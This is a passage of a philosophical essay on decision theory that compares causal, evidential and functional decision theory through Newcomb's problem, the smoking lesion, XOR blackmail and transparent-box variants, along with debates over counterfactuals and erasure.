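Hindsight raises the same difficulty here as it did after the exam. A two-boxer who walks away with $1,000 knows what she did. If she reads the one-boxers' row as what she would have received by taking one box, the row describes a version of her that never existed, so Leong is right in this case that the table contains a counterfactual. The payoff depends on how one constructs that version.

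### Building the world where she chose otherwise

Suppose an agent took one box and got $1,000,000 because the predictor correctly predicted her choice. An interventionist counterfactual changes her act but keeps the prediction and the boxes' contents the same, so she would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. A backtracking counterfactual also changes the history that led to her act, so she would have been inclined to take both boxes, the predictor would have noticed, and she would have got $1,000.

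| | What she got | Other choice, by intervention | Other choice, by backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She took both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

By intervention, both agents do $1,000 better with two boxes. By backtracking, both do $999,000 better with one.

Defenders of CDT favour intervention. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published 1978) starts from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Lewis says that two-boxers like himself distinguish normal counterfactuals from backtracking ones and find only the normal ones persuasive.

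English seems to allow both. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It sounds true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they mean the other kind of conditional. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz discusses a version with two transparent boxes and supposes that the one that might have held the million is empty. It is natural to say that if you were to take only that box, you would get nothing. He accepts a point he credits to Terry Horgan, that when the predictor is very reliable, one can also hear the sentence in a way that makes "you would get a million" true. Kevin Dorst thinks this kind of difficulty is serious for CDT. He argues that its supporters must either accept a theory much closer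 to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

The description of the problem may be ambiguous as well. In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong compares two statements:

- Omega is a perfect predictor.
- An infallible source has told you that Omega will predict your choice correctly.

The first statement suggests that Omega would be right whatever you chose, so one might apply it to every constructed world. One could read the second as a claim about the actual world only. If Omega is right only in the actual world, an intervention can construct a world where it is wrong without breaking the problem's rules. Gibbard and Harper adopt this narrower reading. They take "infallible" to mean that the predictor is in fact always right, and they still recommend taking both boxes. shminux replied to Leong that the two statements mean the same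 thing because there is only one world, and this is correct for someone who never constructs a second one.

### Does one-boxing need backward causation?

In the 2021 post, Leong argued that one-boxing does not require today's choice to affect what was put in a box yesterday, although many people resist it because it seems to. The argument assumes determinism and starts from the fact that counterfactuals are constructed, so the theorist can give the counterfactual world a different past from the actual one. If she changes only the act, an agent disposed to one-box inexplicably takes both boxes. Changing the past as well removes this inconsistency.

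The theorist reasons backwards from the act to the past, but only while building the world. Inside the finished world, causes come before their effects. The agent's inclination leads to the prediction and later to the act, under the same laws as ours. If somebody insists that any difference between the pasts of two such worlds is backward causation, Leong would accept the label and ask why it matters. Leong would also replace "if I had chosen differently, the past would have been different" with the more careful claim that a version of me who chooses differently belongs in a world with a different past.

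This seems right as a defence against the charge of backward causation, but it is less clear that it gives anyone a reason to one-box. Consistency can't be the whole reason for preferring backtracking, because the walker with the umbrella also has a consistent alternative, in which the forecast was dry and she left her umbrella at home. Nobody thinks this is a reason for her to leave it at home today. The relevant difference seems to be that she has read the forecast, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has not seen into the opaque box. But that is a difference in what they know, and it would disappear if both boxes were transparent.

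An act can also be consistent with more than one past. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, some two-boxers have pasts that led it to predict one-boxing, and a theorist could choose one of those pasts for her two-boxing world. To get a definite payoff, she has to weight the possible pasts by their probability given the act. The expected payoff of two-boxing is then $11,000, the same figure as in the table of kinds.

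### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, a two-boxer, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt people like him by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The one-boxers have their millions, and they think this shows that two-boxers chose irrationally.

Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, their opaque boxes were empty, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, in case anyone thinks the irrational choice causes the reward. Irrationality can certainly benefit people. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality.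 It would be good to fall below that level, but that doesn't make it rational to reason badly.

Lewis hoped that everyone could accept the moral, including people who think one-boxing is rational. To find out, he tried to construct a problem that would put one-boxers in his position. In it, the predictor announces that it will now leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard.

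- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the million awaits one-boxers, which makes one-boxing rational by that standard.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the million awaits two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational.
- If neither is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out this policy. One-boxers can never know in advance that the irrational choice will pay, because knowing this would make that choice rational by their standard. Lewis concluded that the two sides are at a standoff, and the philosopher Adam Bales has more recently defended the same verdict. A one-boxer could take the result as a merit of EDT, while a two-boxer could take it as a sign that one-boxers have confused being rational with expecting good news.

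Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* makes both theories look absurd. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks people who touch it and gives a worse shock to those who don't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a melody for anyone who touches it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet and spends his day in pain, while students who walk past feel nothing.

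In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good. If a device on the ceiling foresaw that Evidentia would refrain today, the visitor received twenty shocks last week. Shocking her now would therefore be good news about last week, although its only effect on her would be pain. When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, Evidentia refuses to listen. According to Elga, the two situations differ only in superficial details, and almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational. He conjectures that our intuitions respond to those details and are therefore poor evidence for either side.

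### Equal opportunity

Two-boxers often complain that the comparison behind the taunt is unfair. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe protests that the one-boxer Erica had more money in front of her. According to Lu's summary, the decision theorist James Joyce similarly replies that rationality requires people to do the best they can with the options they have, and that two-boxers have worse options than one-boxers.

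Wells gives this reply its most careful form. He first rejects a quick version of the success argument, on which one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return and rational people maximise expected return. "Expected return" here is just the EDT value, so the argument is circular. The better version is an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers get richer, supposedly because they choose rationally.

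Wells then describes a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one for people who appear to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month, while Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes. Blue becomes much richer because their opportunities are unequal, even though Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time and Green takes all the money available. Newcomb's predictor might similarly use a brain scan and fill the box for people with a neural property *E*, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks the one-boxers' wealth would then have the same explanation as Blue's.

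The example does show that being richer isn't enough to prove someone more rational. It shows less about Newcomb's problem, because Green knows their own eye colour and can tell before choosing that the million is probably not there. So EDT also favours two boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. An agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has *E*, and her choice is strong evidence about it. The two sides already disagreed about whether that evidence should guide her.

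Wells makes a more ambitious argument that turns the taunt against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and she gets the same box either way. Taking it for free earns her $1,000 on average and paying for it loses her $2,000 on average, so on these facts alone it would be a mistake to pay.

Next, a predictor foresees whether she will pay for the box, and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and it foresees that she will take the box for free, it turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and it foresees that she will pay, it leaves the light off. In the other two cases it tosses a coin to decide. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who has seen the light calculates these EDT values:

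| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | cheque for certain: $3,000 | cheque with probability 2/3: about $2,667 |
| Light off | cheque with probability 1/3: about −$3,667 | bill for certain: −$4,000 |

Whichever way the light is, paying looks better to an EDT agent. She can foresee that this reasoning will lose her $2,000 on average, so she accepts an offer to decide without looking at the light for a fee of $2,000. She then takes the box for free and loses only $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gave both agents the same opportunities, so Wells thinks that this time the difference in wealth reflects a difference in rationality.

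Wells rejects the defence that the EDT agent would do just as well if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free, because the CDT agent can't commit herself either and still does well. This is a strong argument against applying the EDT formula afresh after each new piece of information, but not against a pure-reality table that sorts agents by policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Agents who look and then take the box for free average $1,000. Those who pay the fee and take the box for free average −$1,000, and those who look and then pay for the box average −$2,000. The agents who receive the most here act as CDT recommends, although in Newcomb's problem the agents who receive the most are one-boxers.

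Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, also describes a case with several stages in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. He warns against making much of such results, since for almost any two theories we can come up with a case where one does better on average than the other.

### Predictors that are hostile to one kind of agent

If almost any theory can lose to another in some problem, the success argument works only if we can tell which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, hoped to find a theory that does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but they said they could not yet define fairness precisely. *Decisions are not about changing the world* quotes their example, in which someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does, so Fiona always loses while agents that follow other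 theories might win.

They also offered a rough criterion, that the outcome should depend only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that this criterion is neutral. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem fails it, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Defenders of EDT will want to measure dependence by evidence. He adds that CDT agents do better than FDT agents if we compare agents who face the same options. But if we also count how an agent's dispositions affect which options it gets, FDT agents may do better, unless someone has set out to punish them.

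shminux claims that listing worlds avoids the problem of hostile predictors. He imagines a predictor that gives an agent $100 unless it foresees that she will use a certain decision theory, DT1. On another occasion, she may face a predictor that penalises the alternative, DT2.

| Kind of agent | Payoff when the predictor penalises DT1 | Payoff when the predictor penalises DT2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
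| Always uses DT1 | $0 | $100 |
| Always uses DT2 | $100 | $0 |
| Uses the theory that earns the reward | $100 | $100 |
| Uses the theory that draws the penalty | $0 | $0 |

An agent who uses whichever theory earns the reward always wins. shminux concludes that listing worlds shows which type of agent would always get the maximum payoff, however unfair the predictor tries to be.

The commenter dxu answered with a counterexample. Agent A chooses by listing worlds as shminux describes. Omega predicts whether A will press a red button or a blue one. It then tells a copy of A, and later A itself, that pressing the predicted button earns nothing and pressing the other earns $1,000,000. Omega tortures anyone who refuses to press either button. Omega is always right about A, so A never wins. Agent B presses a button at random. Since the prediction is about A, B has an even chance of winning and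 averages $500,000. Another commenter, Dacyn, added agent C, who does the opposite of what A would do and always gets the $1,000,000.

Someone objected that this amounts to Omega disliking A, and that no decision theory can protect an agent from a stranger who wants to punch it in the face. dxu agreed and said the point was that the game is unfair to A and listing worlds can't change that. shminux replied that his claim was about worlds that every agent sees as possible, and that a world in which A escapes punishment is not possible for A.

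He is right about A. Before A chooses, it can consider a world in which it presses red and one in which it presses blue. The prediction matches the act in both, and both pay nothing. So A has no better option, and its losses aren't evidence that it chooses badly.

But this gives up shminux's original claim. A list of payoffs for this game shows A getting nothing, B averaging $500,000 and C getting $1,000,000. C does best, but A cannot become C, because C does the opposite of A. If A changed how it chooses, Omega would predict the change. The agent in shminux's example could win by switching theories only because the predictor did not penalize switching. As another commenter pointed out, a predictor could also punish agents for listing worlds and choosing the best. It is also unclear which worlds shminux's reply covers. If an agent lists every world that some agent sees as possible, the list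 includes C's win, which A cannot achieve. If it lists only the worlds that every agent sees as possible, the list may be empty.

The example also shows that an unfair game can produce payoffs that look fair. Suppose Omega predicts that A will press red. Everyone who presses red gets nothing and everyone who presses blue gets the million, so the results look fair when sorted by button, and A seems to have pressed the wrong one. Intervention gives the same impression, since it holds the prediction at red and implies that A would have won by pressing blue. The unfairness is visible only if one imagines A pressing blue and lets the prediction change too. A defender of pure reality can do this while A's choice is still unknown, by treating both acts as open possibilities. Once everyone knows that A pressed red, doing this requires a backtracking counterfactual.

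Two-boxers, like A, say that the million was never available to them, but they can use this excuse only if they already know that they will take both boxes. None of the worlds that A has to consider contains a million for A, whereas an undecided agent in Newcomb's problem still has to consider one that does, the world in which she takes a single box. An agent who already knows that she will take both boxes has ruled that world out, so she can say that it was not possible for her.

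## The smoking lesion: when the better-paid agents are not better deciders

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies, worried about their profits, suggested that smoking was not to blame and that certain genes cause both cancer and a desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, points out that the companies assumed people who believed this would go on smoking. But according to EDT, those people should quit, because smoking would still be bad news about their genes even if it did them no harm.

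Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version of the case that they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Some people have a lesion in an artery that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. Smoking has no effect on cancer. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

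To make a table of kinds, we also need to know how common the lesion is and who smokes. Suppose half the population has it, 90% of people with the lesion smoke, and 10% of people without it do. Suppose also that everyone who smokes gets the $1,000, with or without the lesion. In a group of 1,000 people, the averages are:

| | Smokers | Their average | Non-smokers | Their average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
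| With the lesion | 450 | $11,000 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Without the lesion | 50 | $991,000 | 450 | $990,000 |
| Everyone | 500 | $109,000 | 500 | $892,000 |

Smokers with the lesion, for example, have a 1% chance of the million, which is worth $10,000, and they get $1,000 for smoking. Non-smokers do better overall by $783,000, because most of them don't have the lesion. But smokers are $1,000 ahead both among people with the lesion and among people without it.

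Many people think the richer group in Newcomb's problem chose better, but few think so about the richer group in the smoking lesion problem. Schwarz's chapter notes that business class passengers are generally richer than economy passengers, but that nobody gets rich by flying business class. The chapter uses this comparison against one-boxers, but it fits the non-smokers better, because they had good arteries before they decided whether to smoke.

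### How finely to sort the agents

Not smoking looks better in the table if we sort people only into smokers and non-smokers, but smoking looks better if we also sort them by lesion, making four kinds. All the figures describe the same 1,000 people, and the table doesn't determine which kinds to use.

One might try sorting agents as finely as possible. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does this with equations for the lesion, smoking, cancer and the payoff. Each equation includes an error term for everything else that affects its quantity. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms. Given those values, the equations determine whether she has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and how well off she is. Each kind of agent therefore does only one thing, so a record of what these agents actually receive contains one payoff for each kind and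 nothing to compare it with. Sjölander gets the missing payoff by asking what the agent would have received if something outside the model had set her smoking differently, which is a counterfactual.

Sorting by the wrong feature can also mislead us. Suppose we sort by cancer instead of the lesion. Among people with cancer, smokers get $1,000 and non-smokers get nothing. Among people without cancer, smokers get $1,001,000 and non-smokers get $1,000,000. Smokers are again $1,000 ahead in both groups.

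In a second world, there is no lesion and smoking causes cancer, but the rates of smoking and cancer are the same as in the lesion population, with 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers getting cancer. If we sort people by whether they get cancer, smokers still come out $1,000 ahead in both groups, even though smoking is killing them. Sorting this way repeats the mistake of the student who held her exam result fixed while deciding whether to study. Although the rates are the same in both worlds, sorting by cancer is harmless in the first and leads to terrible decisions in the second.

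### Eight possible worlds

*Decisions are not about changing the world* lists eight worlds for this case, one for each combination of smoking or not, lesion or no lesion, and cancer or no cancer. shminux adds an assumption not stated in the problem, that people without the lesion don't enjoy smoking and get nothing from it. He concludes that an agent who smokes has the higher expected payoff. CDT gives the same answer, although shminux's method is supposed to ignore causes.

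Two commenters pointed out that the list should give $1,000,000 to people with neither the lesion nor cancer, whether or not they smoke, and one added that its probabilities did not sum to 1. A third objected that the assumption about enjoyment changes the problem. That seems a little harsh, since Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar when they formalise the case, giving people without the lesion a payoff of −$1 for smoking.

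The mistakes are easy to fix, but fixing them shows where shminux's answer comes from. The next table keeps his assumption about enjoyment, corrects the payoffs, and assigns the probabilities in two ways, both of which assume that half the population has the lesion.

| | Payoff if she smokes | Payoff if she doesn't | Probability, same for both acts | Probability among smokers | Probability among non-smokers |
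| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion, cancer | $1,000 | $0 | 0.495 | 0.891 | 0.099 |
| Lesion, no cancer | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| No lesion, cancer | $0 | $0 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| No lesion, no cancer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.099 | 0.891 |

If the probabilities are the same for both acts, smoking is worth $500,500 and not smoking is worth $500,000. If we take them from the population, smoking is worth $108,900 and not smoking is worth $892,000. So shminux's conclusion depends on giving the lesion the same probability in worlds where she smokes and worlds where she doesn't. The commenter who checked the sums thought this was the core of the problem, and described the probability of the lesion as independent of smoking. It is independent only in the sense that smoking doesn't cause the lesion. In the population the two are correlated,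 since 90% of smokers have the lesion and only 10% of non-smokers do.

shminux denies that causes matter here. On his account, the correlation between wanting to smoke and getting cancer is all that counts. It makes no difference whether a lesion produces both, the desire produces the cancer or the cancer produces the desire, although it might matter if somebody could cure the lesion. He is right about these three possibilities, because in none of them does lighting a cigarette do any damage. But he leaves out the possibility that smoking causes cancer, which is the one an agent would most want to rule out before she smoked.

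### A reason to hold the lesion fixed

The augmented-reality view can explain why the lesion should have the same probability whichever act we consider. Smoking causes neither the lesion nor the cancer, so if we intervene to make a smoker abstain, both stay as they were and she is $1,000 worse off.

Sjölander separates the two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Let *A* be 1 for people who smoke and 0 for people who don't, and let *U* be the payoff. The statistical association between smoking and payoff is

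E(*U* | *A* = 1) − E(*U* | *A* = 0) = $109,000 − $892,000 = −$783,000

Here E is the average over the population, and the figures are the ones in the first table. Let *U*(*a*) be the payoff a person would get if an intervention set her act to *a*. The causal effect of smoking is

E(*U*(1)) − E(*U*(0)) = $501,000 − $500,000 = $1,000

The first line compares people who actually smoke with people who don't, and EDT chooses by this association. The second compares a population in which everyone smokes with the same population in which nobody does, and CDT chooses by this causal effect. Half the people have the lesion in either case, so the population as a whole could not reach the non-smokers' average of $892,000.

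Adding constructed worlds isn't enough, however, because a theorist could construct them by backtracking. People who abstain usually don't have the lesion, so a world in which this smoker abstains for ordinary reasons is probably one in which she was born without it. By that method, she would have averaged $892,000 as a non-smoker. Backtracking supported one-boxing, but here it supports giving up a harmless pleasure, even though abstaining can't change the artery she was born with. So a defender of augmented reality needs a rule about what to hold fixed, and the causal rule works well for the lesion.

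A defender of pure reality could answer that causal knowledge comes from actual events. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of many volunteers to decide whether that volunteer must smoke or abstain. Both groups will contain about the same share of people with the lesion, and the smokers will average $1,000 more. The researchers can observe this result without imagining anything contrary to fact. But the agent is not in the trial, and no coin is choosing for her. If she compares herself to the volunteers who were assigned to smoke, she should smoke, and if she compares herself to people who smoked because they felt like it, she should abstain. She still needs a reason to prefer the first comparison, and the obvious reason is that the trial shows what smoking would do to her.

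Sjölander also proposes scoring a decision theory by the average payoff that would result if an official imposed it on everybody, perhaps through education. If people's beliefs about the payoffs are accurate, and the theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT. The standard is clear, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects CDT's counterfactuals, because imposing a theory on everybody is itself an intervention.

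### The tickle defence

EDT can reach the same answer without any reference to causes. The lesion is supposed to make people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices that she wants a cigarette therefore already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Suppose 70% of people who feel this craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. Her chance of cancer is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6% whether or not she smokes. Since she would enjoy smoking, EDT recommends it. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" that the lesion would have to produce.

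The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the defence in the 1980s, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out his reasoning. Let *C* be the common cause (here, the lesion), *A* the act of smoking, and *T* a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The lesion can influence her act only through her beliefs and desires. So once *T* is given, the lesion makes no further difference: P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not-*C*).
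2. An agent who knows her own mind is certain of *T*. For her, P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | not-*C*).
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(*C* | *A*) = P(*C* | not-*A*). Smoking is no evidence of the lesion, and so no evidence of cancer.

Statisticians say that *T* "screens off" the lesion from the act. This is the pure-reality view's best answer to how finely to sort agents into kinds. An agent should look at people who know about themselves what she knows about herself, and compare how the smokers and nonsmokers among them fare. With this rule, she can choose which kinds to use without any view about causation. The rule also explains why such medical cases rarely trouble anyone in practice, since people usually have some idea what they want.

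The defence works only if the agent knows the right amount, though. If *T* is so complete that it settles what she will do, everyone who shares it acts the same way, and she is back with kinds that contain one act each. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in Newcomb's problem the defence can be read as driving the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, which leaves two-boxing as the only act EDT can recommend. To explain how she comes to know *T*, Simon Huttegger models her as learning about herself by deliberating, and revising her probabilities as she finds herself leaning one way. Khan finds that in problems with this structure she ends up agreeing with CDT however the details are filled in. In Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which city she will be in and each city looks worse as she leans towards it, the details matter and EDT and CDT may still disagree.

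### When the tickle doesn't help

The defence fails if the agent can't detect the desire. In the formal model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion value smoking differently from people without it, but the agent doesn't know which preferences she has, so her act could reveal them. Eells objected that it is unrealistic to ask people to choose in ignorance of their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem misleads an EDT agent. If she lived among people who all used EDT, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The correlation must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, and she must not know this either. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

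One can also rule out the tickle by stipulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds such a condition to Newcomb's problem. Nothing a participant knows about herself, including an initial inclination towards one box, may change how accurate she takes the prediction to be, given her choice. With a similar condition on the lesion case, smoking remains evidence of the lesion whatever the agent feels. The tickle defence would still show that EDT gives sensible advice in lifelike cases, but it would not apply to the stipulated one.

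A lesion might affect people's reasoning instead of their desires. Khan reports that Eells assumed a common cause could not do this to any important degree, because training and general genetic make-up would outweigh its influence. If he was wrong, and the lesion makes people quicker to accept arguments for smoking, an agent could know all her desires and still learn something about her arteries from the conclusion she reached.

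In other problems perfect self-knowledge doesn't help. In one that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. She gets the letter. Paying now means that she has no termites and refusing means that she does, so EDT tells her to pay, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Even if she knows her own mind completely and expects to pay, the correlation remains, because it comes from the rule for sending letters.

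Here shminux's method does better than EDT, because he sorts agents by policy before any letter arrives. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. People who would refuse to pay lose $100,000 on average, all from termites. People who would pay lose $100,900, because they have termites just as often and also pay $1,000 whenever they don't have them. In general, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of termites. This calculation assumes that both kinds of people are equally likely to have termites, which nothing in the story contradicts. Sorting by policy doesn't solve the smoking lesion for the pure-reality view, because the lesion makes people more likely to adopt the policy of smoking, and so smokers and non-smokers are not equally likely to have it.

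Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being green after heads and a 90% chance of being red after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will do the same thing every time he sees red. If he refuses to pay, a red light makes him 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may already have rigged the light he is looking at, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying can't affect the coin. The calculation relies on a disputed view about what someone should believe when he doesn't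 know which round he is in, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge. Comparing policies in a table again leads to the better choice, which is to refuse, because the coin lands tails equally often for payers and refusers and the payers end up poorer.

Most supporters of FDT would smoke in the lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Their reason, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, is that an accurate prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns, while her cancer is only correlated with it. A defender of pure reality can reply that the predictor actually modelled her and the lesion did not. But when her choice is evidence in both cases, explaining why that fact matters seems to require a counterfactual about what would have changed if her procedure had returned something else.

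## Transparent boxes: when what the agent sees leaves only one act

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise has left it empty. She walks in and sees the million. If the predictor is perfect, she can now work out what she will do:

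1. The large box is full.
2. The predictor fills it only if it foresees that the agent will one-box on seeing it full.
3. The predictor is never wrong.
4. So I will one-box.

With an opaque box, she could list two worlds but not know which was hers. Here, seeing the money rules one out. The pure-reality model contains only one world, in which she one-boxes and leaves with the million, so "what should she do?" has only one possible answer.

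EDT cannot assign a value to two-boxing here, because the agent gives that act a probability of zero. If the predictor is occasionally wrong, EDT can value two-boxing and recommends it. The agent can see the million, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 to her and one-boxing $1,000,000. An EDT agent who takes one box when the large box is opaque will therefore take both when it is transparent.

This is awkward for the pure-reality view. In the original problem, it was natural to sort players by act alone because a player couldn't tell whether her box was full, but here she can. Under the tickle defence, she compares herself with people who know what she knows. If she does that here and the predictor is fallible, she finds that two-boxers who see a million end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers who see a million. To favour one-boxing, a defender of pure reality has to sort agents by policy instead.

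| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Average with a perfect predictor | Average if it is right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Agents who one-box on seeing a full box do far better. But this table is most useful to someone who hasn't looked yet. An agent who has seen the million and trusts the predictor completely learns from the table only that she has one of the lucrative policies.

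### Trivial problems and the dual perspective

This is a trivial decision problem, since only one act is open to the agent. According to Leong's *Reference Post* (2020), the natural answer to "What action should we take?" is "The only action that we can take!" Leong calls this the Triviality Perspective. It implies that the agent who sees the million should one-box, but Leong admits that this claim is boring and offers little insight into decision theory. Any problem becomes trivial in this sense once its description fully specifies the agent and the universe. Often a much less complete description is enough, and *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that if we know an agent maximises its payoff, we know what it will do unless two options tie.

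From the Counterfactual Perspective, the same question is about a set of constructed worlds, one for each act. CDT and FDT construct these worlds differently, but in both theories adding them makes the problem non-trivial.

Leong thinks we can accept both perspectives as long as we don't mix them, and calls this the Dual Perspective. We use the Triviality Perspective to talk about what actually happens and the Counterfactual Perspective to analyse decisions. This handles the exam example well, because the student took a fixed result from one perspective and a free choice from the other.

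The Dual Perspective is less helpful with the boxes, because it does not settle which facts to carry over into a constructed world, and that is what the two sides disagree about. One might accuse a two-boxer of the same mistake, because she combines the million from the actual world with an act from a constructed one. But a defender of CDT has a principled reason for keeping the million, since the two-boxer's act doesn't cause it to be there.

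Leong had earlier hoped that the agent's own knowledge would settle it. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Player 2 hears one of two things:

- If she hears that they will both choose alike, she considers two worlds, AA and BB.
- If she hears that Player 1 will choose A, she considers AA and a world where only she chooses B.

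The physical situation is the same except for what Player 2 hears, so Leong concluded that these counterfactuals are about what one knows. A commenter on the post, apparently shminux, agreed and listed the worlds this way.

However, if Player 2 hears both statements, only AA is left. An agent who sees the million likewise has only one act left. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* therefore revises the earlier view by defining some counterfactuals by what an agent would know in an imagined state of ignorance. This is a large concession for anyone who wants to stay within pure reality, because shminux's worlds were supposed to be ones the agent cannot yet rule out, and this agent has ruled out the world where she takes both boxes.

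### Erasure

Leong calls the method of producing this ignorance erasure. For the transparent boxes, it goes as follows:

1. Erase the information about which act the agent will perform. The full box reveals this, so erase the fact that she sees it full as well.
2. List the agents who are consistent with what remains. Some of them one-box in the end, and others two-box.
3. Compare their payoffs. One-boxers see the million and receive it. Two-boxers see an empty box and receive $1,000.
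4. Endorse one-boxing.

The question has changed slightly, from one about an agent looking at a million dollars to one about whoever is in the room at the end, whatever she sees.

If we erase too much about how an agent decides, her acts may no longer have definite payoffs. In another of Leong's examples, an agent who one-boxes will then be offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while one who two-boxes will be offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. If we erase even the fact that she prefers more money to less, one-boxers may end up with $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and two-boxers with $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong solves this by treating all three decisions as a single policy and comparing policies. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

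A commenter under Leong's post objected that choosing which information to erase involves so many free parameters that forgetting barely simplifies the problem, because someone who knew what to forget would already know which counterfactuals to use. The commenter preferred to let agents consider acts that are inconsistent with what they know, arguing that a robot has a clear set of possible actions even if it can predict which one it will perform, and that the hard part is working out what would follow from the others. Leong replied that it is easier to explain why we should care about consistent worlds than about contradictory ones, but admitted to having spent little time on how to choose what to forget.

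The choice matters a great deal. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, from November 2019, Leong notes that three assumptions together make it impossible for a two-boxer to face a full box, so we have to relax at least one of them. Depending on which one we relax, we get different advice:

| Assumption relaxed | What a two-boxer gets | Better act |
| --- | --- | --- |
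| The agent sees the million | $1,000 | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| The predictor fills the box only for agents it expects to one-box | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |

Each of these is a consistent way to make the problem nontrivial, so consistency can't be the reason for relaxing the first assumption.

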